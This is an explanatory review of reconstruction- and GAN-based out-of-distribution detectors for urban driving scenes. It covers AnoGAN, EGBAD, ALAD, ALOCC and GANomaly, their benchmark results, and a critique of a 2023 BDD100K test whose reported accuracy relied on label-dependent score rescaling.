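# Can reconstruction-based out-of-distribution detectors work on complex urban driving scenes?

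## What is a reconstruction-based detector, and what must it do in a street scene?

Reconstruction-based detectors are designed to recognise out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are inputs unlike the data a model learned from. Many authors call these inputs "anomalies" or "novelties". The detector learns to reproduce ordinary images and treats whatever it reproduces badly as unfamiliar. In a vehicle, it would run alongside the perception network and raise an alarm when that network's output should not be trusted.

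A perception network needs such an alarm because it can confidently assign a known class to an object that fits none of its classes. Semantic segmentation means assigning one of a fixed set of classes to every pixel of an image, and most segmentation networks for street scenes have 19 classes, such as road, sidewalk, car, person and bicycle. For each pixel, the network computes class probabilities that add up to one and picks the class with the highest probability, so it picks a known class even when none fits. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) reports a test in which a segmentation network labeled a tiger in a street image "person" with high confidence.

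*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) notes that networks with a closed set of classes tend to be overconfident on objects absent from their training data. This overconfidence is a worse problem than the wrong label, because a low probability would otherwise be enough to flag the object. A tiger labelled as a person might do little harm, since a car should brake for either, but a network that must choose a known class could also label a crate on the carriageway as "road".

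### The reconstruction idea

In *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995) trained a network to reproduce its input, using only examples of the class they wanted to recognise. The network should then reproduce new examples of that class accurately and everything else badly, so the size of the error can be used to classify an input. They called the system Hippo and compared it with C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees.

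Image detectors follow the same recipe. The developer collects normal images and trains a model to output a copy of each. In operation the model receives a new image x and produces a reconstruction x̂. Comparing the two gives the anomaly score, which *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) writes as the squared reconstruction error, summed over all pixels:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

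If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the image. Someone has to choose the threshold separately from training, usually by deciding how many false alarms on normal images are acceptable. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) still describes the method this way, with a threshold that may be static or adaptive, and says its main advantage is that it needs no labelled examples of faults. This advantage is greater on a road, where nobody can list in advance every object that might fall off a lorry.

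Reconstruction-based detectors assume, roughly as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) puts it, that a model trained on normal data will reconstruct normal test images better than anomalous ones. This requires low error on normal images and high error on unfamiliar ones. Training directly reduces the error on normal images, because that error is the model's loss, but nothing in the loss raises the error on unfamiliar images. That error will be high only if the model is so constrained that what it learns from normal images is useless for reconstructing anything else. This is plausible for a model of handwritten threes, but much less obvious for one that must already reproduce buses, trees, shop signs and wet asphalt.

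### Autoencoders, variational autoencoders and GANs

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses the image into a list of numbers, called the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Because the code holds far fewer numbers than the image, the networks have to exploit regularities in the training images, such as recurring patterns and features that occur together.

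A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the single code with a distribution of possible codes. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn at random from that distribution. A penalty during training keeps these distributions close to one standard bell-shaped distribution, so that neighbouring codes give similar images. *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (2018) summarises a method by An and Cho that draws many codes for the same image and uses them to estimate a "reconstruction probability" as its anomaly score, which should be low for an anomaly.

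A generative adversarial network (GAN) starts from the other end. Its generator G turns a random code z into an image G(z). A second network, the discriminator D, receives real and generated images and outputs the probability that an image is real. Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*, give the usual objective:

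min over G, max over D of: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first term is large when D classifies real images as real, and the second is large when D classifies generated images as fake. Training adjusts D's weights to raise the sum and G's weights to lower it. G can lower it only by generating images that D classifies as real. After training, G can generate realistic normal images, but it cannot map a given image back to a code, so a detector has to add a way to do this. GANomaly, the detector that Habib and colleagues tried on street images, uses encoders. Some detectors measure the error by comparing pixels, while others compare features inside a network or the latent codes.

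### Digits and streets

Much of the research on driving scenes uses two collections of images. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) presents one of them, recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German, between spring and autumn. The team deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. Annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 images in detail, spending more than an hour and a half on each, and labelled another 20,000 coarsely. They used 30 classes, and the benchmark drops those that are too rare, leaving 19. The finely labelled images contain on average 7 people and about 12 vehicles each.

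BDD100K, the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), covers far more varied conditions than Cityscapes. It contains 100,000 videos of 40 seconds each, gathered from drivers in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and elsewhere in the United States. Tags distinguish six kinds of weather and three times of day, and there are about as many night videos as day videos. Ten thousand images have pixel labels, and the segmentation results cover the same 19 classes as Cityscapes. The two datasets differ enough that a network trained on Cityscapes confused even sky and traffic signs on BDD100K images.

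Researchers create "unseen" objects from such a dataset by withholding classes from training. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, removed every BDD100K image with a motorcycle, bicycle or train from the training and validation sets. That left 6,280 training images, and 810 images with the withheld objects became the test set, BDD-Anomaly.

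Habib and colleagues point out that most GAN-based detectors had been applied to much simpler images. An MNIST image shows one handwritten digit in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. A CIFAR-10 image is in colour at 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and shows one object from ten classes such as cat or truck. A BDD100K frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels holds about 2.8 million numbers.

Street images probably differ from digit images more in layout than in size. A digit sits in the middle of an empty field, while streets have no common layout. Cordts and colleagues measured this by predicting, at every pixel position, the class that was most frequent there in the training images. The overlap between predicted and true regions was about 10%, where 100% is perfect. Copying the labels of the training image with the most similar label map raised it to only 21%. Hendrycks and colleagues argue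 that reconstruction works in relatively simple domains such as brain scans and product inspection, but is less suitable for streets because their layout and lighting vary.

### How to read the scores

Three numbers recur in this literature. Each applies to whole images or to single pixels, so "item" below can mean either.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomalous item scores higher than a random normal one. Random guessing gives 50%. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision (the share of flagged items that are anomalous) over all levels of recall (the share of anomalous items that the detector flags). Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of anomalous items in the data. FPR95 is the share of normal items that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous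 ones.

Suppose a test has 1,000 normal items and 10 anomalous ones. Fifty normal items get the highest scores, followed by all 10 anomalies, then the other 950 normal items. Each anomaly outscores 950 of the 1,000 normal items, so AUROC is 95% and FPR95 is 5%, which both look good. But a user who wants to catch all 10 anomalies must accept 60 alarms, 50 of them false, and AUPR is only about 10%. If the test had 1,000 anomalies in the same place in the ranking, AUROC and FPR95 would stay the same, but AUPR would rise to about 85%. It would rise because anomalies were more common, even though the detector was no better at telling them from normal items.

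Anomalous pixels are rare in street scenes. On BDD-Anomaly, the withheld objects fill 0.83% of the pixels. The best detector that Hendrycks and colleagues tried there was MaxLogit, which uses the raw outputs of a segmentation network and reconstructs nothing. It reached an AUROC of 92.6% but an AUPR of only 5.4%. Its FPR95 was 14%, meaning that it flagged 14% of normal pixels at the threshold that caught 95% of anomalous ones. In a typical frame, that would be about 128,000 false pixels for about 7,300 true ones. Blum and colleagues consider AUROC unsuitable for such unbalanced data and rank detectors by average precision, a common way of computing AUPR.

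AUPR values from different datasets are not comparable. Chan and colleagues report that anomalous pixels make up 0.23% of the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, a set of street images with small hazards on the road, and 13.83% of their own RoadAnomaly21. A detector that guesses at random would therefore score about 60 times higher on RoadAnomaly21. FPR95 also needs care, because some authors reverse the roles of normal and anomalous data. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, set the threshold so that 95% of the normal images pass, and report the share of anomalous images that also pass.

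### Three tasks that share a name

On MNIST, the unfamiliar object is the image. In a street scene "anomaly detection" can mean three different jobs:

- **Flagging a whole image.** The detector gives each frame one score. Habib and colleagues want this for a monitor that checks whether the current camera image resembles the training data.
- **Marking unfamiliar pixels.** The detector outputs a map that should light up on the tiger and nowhere else. This is anomaly segmentation.
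- **Noticing a domain shift.** The whole image changes, through weather, light, place or camera, while its objects still belong to known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned from daytime images and goes to work at night.

Many authors call a domain shift a covariate shift, and the arrival of new classes a semantic shift. They disagree about whether a detector should react to a domain shift. *COOkeD* (2025) treats an image with known classes in unusual light as in-distribution, since the classifier ought to cope with it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) likewise argues that many applications may be better served by a model that copes with mild shifts than by one that only reports them, and that anyone who wants detection must say which shift they mean.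 By contrast, *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) counts fog and foreign streets among the things a car must detect.

Their experiments also show how badly success at one job can predict success at another. They took two segmentation networks whose purpose is to mark unknown objects, U3HS and Prior2Former, and averaged each network's pixel-by-pixel uncertainty into one score per image. For comparison they averaged the internal features of U3HS's encoder over the image and measured how densely the training images populate that region of feature space. Cityscapes supplied the normal images. The AUROC values were:

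| Shifted images | U3HS uncertainty | Prior2Former uncertainty | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian streets | 9.5% | 70.2% | 99.8% |
| Real fog, night, rain and snow | 29.5% | 44.9% | 99.9% |
| Another German driving dataset | 37.0% | 18.5% | 99.9% |
| Synthetic rain | 44.6% | 49.7% | 99.1% |
| Synthetic fog | 50.2% | 66.0% | 84.5% |

Taken at face value, 9.5% means that U3HS usually assigned lower uncertainty to Indian streets than to the German ones it was trained on. Its own encoder separated the two almost perfectly, so the object-marking score did not use information that was available. Schmidt and colleagues partly blame the averaging, which is fair, since a better summary of the map might do better. The weak result on synthetic fog is also less bad than it looks. Feature density reached only 67.8% on the lightest fog, which damaged segmentation the least, but 98.5% on the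 densest. Whether missing the lightest fog is an error depends on which of the two conventions one holds.

A detector can also do well on changes in weather but poorly on unknown objects. GradNorm, which Keser and colleagues tested on whole images, reached an AUROC of 98% on dense synthetic fog and 99% on synthetic rain, but only 80% on real road hazards and 45% on objects inserted by computer. *Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a conflict in training. Networks trained to detect unknown objects became too uncertain about known ones whose look had changed, such as cars in unusual colours, while those trained to ignore such changes often missed unknown objects. Chan and colleagues kept this problem out of their results by excluding 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather.

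A detector can be good at flagging whole images but bad at locating the unusual object, or the reverse, even when the weather does not change. If the test frames with motorcycles also happen to be darker than the rest, a whole-image detector can score well by responding to the darkness. A detector that outlines a crate accurately may still be useless for flagging frames if it also marks a few stray pixels in every ordinary street scene.

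## How do GAN-based detectors score an image, and how well did they do on simple benchmarks?

The GAN-based detectors of 2017 and 2018 differ in how they recover a latent code from an image and in what they then compare.

### AnoGAN: searching for the code

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues introduced AnoGAN in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery* (2017). To their knowledge, it was the first anomaly detector to use a GAN. They wanted to find signs of disease in cross-sectional scans of the retina without specifying them in advance. They trained the GAN on a million 64-by-64-pixel greyscale patches from 270 scans of healthy eyes.

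To score a new image x, AnoGAN searches for a code:

1. It draws a random code z and generates the image G(z).
2. It measures the difference between G(z) and x.
3. It calculates how each number in z would have to change to reduce the difference, and moves z slightly in that direction. The weights of the generator and the discriminator stay fixed.
4. It generates an image from the new code and continues in the same way, for 500 rounds in the experiments.

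The difference combines two losses:

L_R(z) = Σ |x − G(z)|

L_D(z) = Σ |f(x) − f(G(z))|

L(z) = (1 − λ) · L_R(z) + λ · L_D(z), with λ = 0.1

L_R measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two images. L_D measures the difference between their features f, the outputs of an intermediate layer of the discriminator. The anomaly score is the loss that remains after the last round. The search should end at a near copy of a healthy retina, but no code should produce a good match for a diseased one.

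The test used 8,192 patches from ten healthy and ten diseased cases, and a patch counted as anomalous if even one pixel showed retinal fluid. AnoGAN reached an AUROC of 89%. When Schlegl and colleagues replaced the generator with an autoencoder, also trained against a discriminator, AUROC fell to 73%. The autoencoder needed no search, but it adapted too well to the diseased images. Most later designs also use an encoder and a decoder, so they could have the same problem.

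In one respect, this test resembles a street scene more than the digit tests do, because the anomaly can be a small part of an otherwise normal image. But the patches all showed similarly aligned tissue, because software had first located the upper and lower borders of each retina and flattened it, and street scenes can't be aligned this way.

The search is also slow. *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection* (2019) lists this among AnoGAN's drawbacks, along with a score that is hard to interpret because it is not a probability. In a later timing test, AnoGAN took 10.8 seconds to process a batch of 32 small CIFAR-10 images, or about a third of a second per image.

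### EGBAD and ALAD: learning the code

An encoder can replace the search if it learns to undo the generator. Zenati, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection*, trained an encoder E together with the generator and the discriminator. Their detector became known as EGBAD. Its discriminator receives pairs, either a real image with its code, (x, E(x)), or a generated image with the code behind it, (G(z), z). In theory the two kinds of pair become indistinguishable only when E reverses G. The score is

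A(x) = α · ‖x − G(E(x))‖₁ + (1 − α) · L_D(x), with α = 0.9

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. L_D is either the discriminator's loss when it classifies the pair (x, E(x)) as real or, as in AnoGAN, a difference between discriminator features. The feature version worked better. EGBAD needed about 9 milliseconds for a batch of MNIST digits, where AnoGAN needed 7 seconds.

In practice, training often doesn't reach the theoretical solution, so the reconstruction G(E(x)) may look unlike x even for a normal image, and the detector would raise a false alarm. In *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection*, Zenati, Romain and colleagues (2018) tried to prevent this by adding two more discriminators in a successor called ALAD. One learns to distinguish the pair (x, x) from (x, G(E(x))), which pushes the other networks to reconstruct normal images faithfully. The other does the same for codes,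 with the pairs (z, z) and (z, E(G(z))).

ALAD's score is a distance between features of the image-pair discriminator:

A(x) = ‖f(x, x) − f(x, G(E(x)))‖₁

The score uses features because two images can look alike and still differ in many pixels. The group's own comparison gives little support for this choice. On CIFAR-10, the feature score and a plain pixel difference both reached an AUROC of 60.7%. On photographed house numbers, the feature score reached 57.5% and the squared pixel difference 58.3%.

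### ALOCC: reconstructing first, then asking the discriminator

*Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection* (Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues, 2018) presents a detector, usually called ALOCC, that scores an image by the output of a GAN's discriminator rather than by reconstruction error. A network R receives a normal image with added noise and learns to output a clean copy, while the discriminator D learns to tell originals from copies. Training combines the usual GAN objective with 0.4 times the squared reconstruction error. At test time, the image x first passes through R, and the detector flags it if D(R(x)) falls below a threshold. R should clean up familiar images and distort unfamiliar ones, which makes the two easier for D to separate.

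Passing an image through R before the discriminator scores it improves detection slightly. In one test, the familiar images came from a single category of Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, and half of the test images came from its "clutter" category. The discriminator reached an AUROC of 93.2% without R and 94.2% with it. With five familiar categories, the figures were 91.3% and 92.3%.

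Sabokrou and colleagues acknowledge that ALOCC's performance depends heavily on when training stops. Stopping too early leaves the networks undertrained, and training too long degrades the output of R. They stopped once the reconstruction error on normal images was small, a criterion they called subjective. A developer who has no anomalous examples cannot check whether training stopped at the right time.

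### GANomaly: comparing two codes

GANomaly is the detector that Habib and colleagues later tried on street images. Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2018), in *GANomaly*, designed it with X-ray screening of luggage in mind. It has an encoder and a decoder, which together form the generator G, plus a second encoder and a discriminator:

1. The encoder G_E compresses the image x to a code, z = G_E(x).
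2. The decoder G_D builds the reconstruction from that code, x̂ = G_D(z).
3. The second encoder E compresses the reconstruction to another code, ẑ = E(x̂). It has the same layers as G_E but its own weights.
4. During training, the discriminator D receives x and x̂ and learns to classify the first as real and the second as fake.

Three losses, each averaged over the normal images, train the generator and the second encoder. ‖·‖₂ is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers.

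- **Adversarial loss:** L_adv = ‖f(x) − mean f(x̂)‖₂. Here f is an intermediate layer of the discriminator, and the mean runs over reconstructions. The loss makes reconstructions resemble real images in these features. Akcay and colleagues preferred this to training on the discriminator's real-or-fake output because it makes GAN training more stable.
- **Contextual loss:** L_con = ‖x − x̂‖₁. With the adversarial loss alone, a reconstruction could look realistic and yet show something other than the input. The contextual loss ties it to the input pixel by pixel. It uses absolute differences because squared ones give blurrier images.
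- **Encoder loss:** L_enc = ‖z − ẑ‖₂. This brings the code of a normal image and the code of its reconstruction together.

The total is a weighted sum:

L = w_adv · L_adv + w_con · L_con + w_enc · L_enc

The original weights were 1, 50 and 1, while Habib and colleagues used 1, 20 and 1. Both versions weight pixel accuracy far more heavily than the other two losses, but the three losses have different scales, so one cannot tell from the weights alone which loss dominates.

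The anomaly score compares the two codes once more, this time by absolute differences:

A(x) = ‖G_E(x) − E(G(x))‖₁

The score uses neither the pixel error nor the discriminator. Akcay and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that the lowest in the test set became 0 and the highest became 1. This doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same.

The hypothesis is that the reconstruction leaves out the anomaly. If an image contains an unfamiliar object, G_E still produces a code z that reflects it, but the decoder has learned to generate only normal images and cannot reproduce the object. The second encoder then receives an image without the object, so its code ẑ differs from z.

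For this to work, information about the object has to reach z but not x̂. If G_E discards the object, both codes lack it and the score stays low. If the decoder reproduces the object well, the second encoder receives nearly the original image and may well produce nearly the same code. Habib and colleagues instead expect z itself to be free of the anomaly, since G_E has learned only from normal images. But in that case the two codes should match, and the detector would miss the object.

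The original experiments already contained an exception to the hypothesis. When Akcay and colleagues withheld the digit 2 from training, the generator could still reproduce it. They attributed this to the simplicity of MNIST, where the other digits teach the model enough to draw the missing one. The distance between the codes still separated the 2s from the other digits, and they concluded that this distance can be enough when the input and its reconstruction show no difference. The detector therefore worked on this digit, but the hypothesis doesn't explain why. Perhaps the second encoder, which had never received a 2 in training, coded it differently from the first. The losses don't ensure this, because they only train the two encoders to agree on normal images.

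### Results on digits, small photographs and luggage

These papers turn a classification dataset into an anomaly test in two opposite ways. EGBAD and GANomaly treat one class as anomalous and the other nine as normal, and repeat the experiment for each class. ALAD treats one class as normal and the other nine as anomalous, and ALOCC's digit test also has one normal class.

In EGBAD's MNIST test, the models trained on 80% of the images of normal digits. The test set contained the remaining 20% and all images of the withheld digit. About 36% of the test images were anomalies, so random guessing would give an AUPR of about 36%. EGBAD outperformed both AnoGAN and a variational autoencoder, but Zenati and colleagues plotted the AUPR for each digit without printing the values.

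Akcay and colleagues likewise show GANomaly's results for each digit and each CIFAR-10 class only as charts. On MNIST, they report a higher AUROC for GANomaly than for EGBAD, AnoGAN and the variational autoencoder on every digit. This comparison is doubtful because they took the competitors' results from the EGBAD paper, which reports AUPR on MNIST, whereas they measured AUROC. Unless they had other figures from the EGBAD group, the chart compares two different quantities.

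The good results on MNIST seem sound, since Habib and colleagues roughly reproduced them with somewhat different settings. Their AUROC was high for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 8, and a little below the original for 3 to 7.

ALOCC's results on MNIST are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall at one chosen threshold. Asad, Ullah and colleagues, in *Beyond the Known*, list them as 0.97 when 10% of the test images are outliers and 0.88 when 50% are. If F1 counts the familiar digit as the positive class, as ALOCC's terminology suggests, a detector that accepted every image as familiar would score 0.95 with 10% outliers but only 0.67 with 50%. The 0.88 is therefore better evidence that ALOCC works on digits.

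GANomaly's AUROC was much lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, although still higher than that of AnoGAN and EGBAD for every class. Akcay and colleagues explain that each withheld class resembles one that remains (planes and birds, cats and dogs, horses and deer, cars and trucks).

The ALAD paper reports numerical results, averaged over the ten choices of normal class. Its second dataset, SVHN, contains colour images of digits from photographs of house numbers, at the same 32 by 32 pixel size as CIFAR-10. The comparison includes two older methods that don't use neural networks. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal data, and an isolation forest measures how quickly random splits separate an image from the rest.

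| Method | AUROC on SVHN | AUROC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 50.3% | 58.4% |
| Isolation forest | 51.6% | 60.3% |
| AnoGAN | 54.1% | 59.5% |
| ALAD | 57.5% | 60.7% |

Chance is 50%, and none of these methods scored well enough to be usable. On CIFAR-10, ALAD beat the isolation forest by less than half a percentage point, and AnoGAN did slightly worse than the forest. The SVHN results are more surprising because SVHN contains the same ten digits as MNIST. The difficulty probably comes from features of the photographs, such as colour, background and uneven light, rather than the shapes of the digits. ALAD's paper has no MNIST result under the same protocol that would settle this.

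Zenati and colleagues looked at the cases where ALAD did badly. When 3 was the normal digit, the model also reconstructed digits such as 2 and 5 fairly well. When cars were normal, it also reconstructed trucks and ships fairly well, though the reconstructions looked somewhat like cars. A person would notice the errors, but they were too small to separate the anomalous images from normal ones.

GANomaly had mixed results on luggage scans. On 64-by-64 patches of X-ray images, it reached an AUROC of 74.7% for guns, 66.2% for gun parts and 52.0% for knives, where AnoGAN reached 59.9%. Akcay and colleagues attribute the low knife score to the simple shape of knives. On a UK government dataset with complete concealed firearms, GANomaly reached 88.2%, compared with 71.2% for EGBAD and 70.3% for AnoGAN. The generator failed to reproduce the weapons in these images, as the hypothesis requires.

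Other researchers soon saw the reproduction of unfamiliar images as a problem with the whole approach. In *OCGAN*, Perera and Nallapati (2019) redesigned the latent space so that every code in it would generate an image of the normal class. According to *One-Class Classification* (2021), they did this because an autoencoder trained on a sufficiently varied normal class learns to represent any input well. Their remedy assumes that the normal images form one class, such as a single digit, and it is hard to see what that class would be for a street.

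### Criticism of the benchmarks

In all the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, an unfamiliar object changes most of the input image, but a motorcycle at the edge of a street scene does not.

In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) argue that a detector should react to changes in what an image shows and ignore changes in camera or compression. They show that a common benchmark at the time, which trained a model on CIFAR-10 and used images from other datasets as anomalies, did not require this. A simple statistical model of CIFAR-10's pixel values, with no representation of objects, reached an average precision between 97% and 99.8% on four of the five usual comparison sets. When they withheld one CIFAR-10 class and used it as the anomaly, the same model's average precision fell to 11%, where guessing gives about 10%.

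They also discourage tests in which one class is normal and many others are anomalous, as in the ALAD experiments. They argue that when people really have only one normal class, the anomalies of interest are usually subtle variations of the same object. For example, a screw factory needs to find bent screws, and we learn little about how well a detector would do that by testing it on frogs and aeroplanes. This objection doesn't apply to the retinal test of AnoGAN, because its anomalies were diseased patches of the same tissue.

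They recommend withholding each class in turn and cite GANomaly and EGBAD as two of the few papers that had done so. Repeating the test for every class matters because datasets have accidental regularities. In ImageNet, for example, people often hold ringneck snakes in their hands, so a detector could flag the hands instead of the snake. This protocol is also the closest to urban driving, where the normal data contain many classes and the unseen object belongs to a new one.

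The recommended test is hard even for detectors that don't reconstruct images. Ahmed and Courville trained classifiers on nine CIFAR-10 classes and treated low confidence as a sign that an object was unfamiliar. The classifiers correctly labeled about 96% of images from the known classes, but their average precision in detecting the withheld class was only 35%. Also training them to predict how far an image had been rotated raised this to 40%. Average precision was lower when cars were withheld, at 14% without the rotation task and 17% with it, presumably because trucks remained among the known classes.

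They endorse GANomaly's choice of classes but not its measure. Like Blum and colleagues, they reject AUROC where anomalies are rare. They also object to methods whose developers tune settings on the test anomalies. They do not direct this objection at GANomaly, but it applies there too, because Akcay and colleagues chose the loss weights and the length of the code by comparing AUROC values with the digit 2 as the anomaly. This requires labelled anomalies, which the method is supposed to do without.

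Simple benchmarks are partly defensible as a first check, because a detector that fails on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to succeed on a motorway. Ahmed and Courville allow that even tests across datasets may have some value in this way. But researchers continued to use one-class tests as more than a first check. In 2024 Asad and colleagues, one of whom worked at the car-parts supplier Valeo, still tested a new autoencoder by treating one digit as normal and the other nine as anomalous. It reached an F1 score of 0.97 with 50% outliers. They also tested it on small pictures of clothing and a collection of 100 objects, each photographed 72 times.

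## What happened when GANomaly was tested on Berkeley DeepDrive?

In 2023, Habib and colleagues at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany tested GANomaly on street images, using two scoring rules. With one rule, it flagged 3 of 957 images that contained an unseen object, and with the other it did little better than chance. They also reported an accuracy of 96.3%, but this comes from the way they rescaled the scores.

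### The monitor they wanted to build

The group needed a detector for a safety architecture called the dependability cage. Engineers test a conventional system against written requirements. For a perception network, they have only a collection of labelled images, which may be incomplete and partly mislabelled. Developers therefore struggle to guarantee the network's safety in advance, so the cage keeps checking the system while the car drives.

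*Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) describes two monitors for an automated vehicle. The "qualitative monitor" checks whether the system behaves according to its requirements. The "quantitative monitor" checks whether the system is in a situation for which its developers trained or tested it. If either monitor finds a problem, another component has to bring the vehicle into a safe state, for example by letting it continue with reduced functions. The vehicle also records the data so developers can study the case.

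An out-of-distribution detector would be the core of the quantitative monitor. Rausch and colleagues had built one from a plain autoencoder and validated it on MNIST. Habib and colleagues wanted to know whether a GAN could do the same job on real streets. They reviewed four published detectors, including ALOCC, and chose GANomaly because its published results were good and because it compares latent codes. They asked three questions:

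1. Can GANomaly's results be reproduced on one of its original datasets?
2. Can such a GAN reconstruct large colour images of driving scenes?
3. Can it detect anomalies in them?

They answered yes, yes and no.

Habib and colleagues ran the MNIST replication with settings they had changed to improve reconstructions of street images. Its results still roughly matched the original ones, so a programming error is a less likely explanation for the results on street images.

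### The images

Habib and colleagues used the 10,000 BDD100K images with pixel labels. They treated four of the 19 classes as novel (rider, train, motorcycle and bicycle). An image counted as novel if its labels included any of these, however small the object. They trained GANomaly on 6,239 normal images and tested it on 902 normal and 957 novel ones.

These three numbers add up to 8,098. According to Yu and colleagues, the package has 7,000 training images, 1,000 validation images and 2,000 test images, so that sum is 98 more than the training and validation images combined. Habib and colleagues also used 98 novel images to choose their threshold.

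A comparison with BDD-Anomaly suggests that Habib and colleagues counted those 98 images twice. BDD-Anomaly withholds the same classes except rider, and *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives its split as 6,280 training, 910 validation and 810 test images, or 8,000 in total. Habib and colleagues have 41 fewer training images and 8 fewer normal test images. If those 49 images moved to the novel set because they show riders, that set should contain 859 images. Counting the 98 images again gives 957. Double counting would hardly change the result, since 3 detections among 859 images is still 0.3%.

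### Two scoring rules

GANomaly's original score compares the code of an image x, from the encoder G_E, with the code of its reconstruction G(x), from a second encoder E. Habib and colleagues also tried a version that uses G_E both times:

- **Two-encoder rule:** A(x) = ‖G_E(x) − E(G(x))‖
- **Single-encoder rule:** A(x) = ‖G_E(x) − G_E(G(x))‖

The generator reproduced unseen objects with only slight distortion, so the single-encoder rule was added in the hope of making that distortion easier to detect. The two rules differ most when the reconstruction is good. If the generator returned a perfect copy, the single-encoder score would be zero, but the two-encoder score could still be positive because the two encoders have different weights and may code the same image differently.

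For each rule, they rescaled all scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. They then looked for the threshold that best separated the training images from 98 novel images taken from the test set. They tried values between 0.4 and 0.6 and settled on 0.5 for both rules. The results were:

| | One rule | The other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images passed | 460 | 886 |
| Normal images flagged | 442 | 16 |
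| Novel images passed | 448 | 954 |
| Novel images flagged | 509 | 3 |
| Share of normal images flagged | 49.0% | 1.8% |
| Share of novel images flagged | 53.2% | 0.3% |

The table doesn't name the rules because the paper is inconsistent about which rule produced which result. Its captions attribute the near-chance result to the two-encoder rule and the result with 3 detections to the single-encoder rule, but its text reverses them. The detector fails under both rules, whichever version is correct.

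The near-chance rule flagged 53.2% of the novel images and 49.0% of the normal ones. If its scores contained no information, samples of this size would still produce a gap this wide about 7% of the time. Even if the gap is real, a monitor that flags about half of all normal images is useless in a car.

The other rule flagged normal images more than five times as often as novel ones. The paper nevertheless reports an F1 score of 0.64 for it, along with a precision of 0.48 and a sensitivity of 0.98. A reader could easily take these for the figures of a mediocre detector that misses very little. But they treat "normal" as the class to be found:

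precision = 886 / (886 + 954) = 0.48

sensitivity = 886 / (886 + 16) = 0.98

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) ≈ 0.65

(The paper apparently cut off the last digits instead of rounding.) The sensitivity of 0.98 is therefore the share of normal images that the detector let through. With "novel" as the positive class, precision is 3/19, or 0.16, sensitivity is 3/957, or 0.003, and F1 is 0.006. A monitor that never flagged anything would also get an F1 of 0.65 by the paper's method of counting, and its exact score would be very slightly higher than GANomaly's.

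The 0.3% figure applies to only one threshold. Of 1,859 test images, only 19 scored above 0.5, probably because a few extreme scores stretched the scale and pushed almost all the others into its lower half. A threshold below 0.4 would have flagged more novel images, along with more normal ones, but Habib and colleagues did not try any. AUROC, which takes every threshold into account, would have settled the matter, but they computed it for MNIST and not for the street images. Still, 16 of the 19 highest-scoring images were normal, so there is little reason to expect that a lower threshold would have made the detector useful.

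### Where the 96.3% comes from

Habib and colleagues then rescaled the scores in another way. They used one formula for normal images and another for novel ones:

normal image: s′ = (s − lowest normal score) / (highest normal score − lowest normal score)

novel image: s′ = (s − lowest novel score) / (highest novel score − lowest novel score)

With a threshold of 0.47, the detector now passed 878 of the 902 normal images and flagged 913 of the 957 novel ones, an accuracy of 96.3%.

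This accuracy says nothing about detection, because the person applying the formulas must already know which images are novel. An example with invented numbers shows how much difference that makes. Suppose there are 100 normal and 100 novel images, and 98 images in each group have exactly the same raw score, 5. Only the lowest and the highest image of each group differ:

| Invented scores | Lowest image | 98 typical images | Highest image |
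|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, raw | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Normal, rescaled | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Novel, raw | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Novel, rescaled | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

No threshold on the raw scores can separate the typical normal images from the typical novel ones, because they all score 5. After rescaling, a raw score of 5 becomes (5 − 4)/(9 − 4) = 0.2 if the image is normal and (5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.8 if it is novel. A threshold of 0.47 then classifies 198 of the 200 images correctly, missing only the highest-scoring normal image and the lowest-scoring novel one. This 99% accuracy comes entirely from the four extreme images and the labels, which determine how each score is rescaled.

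In a car, a new camera image arrives without a label, so the software could not select the right formula without already having the answer the detector is meant to provide. The rescaling that Akcay and colleagues used doesn't have this flaw, because it applies the same formula to every test image.

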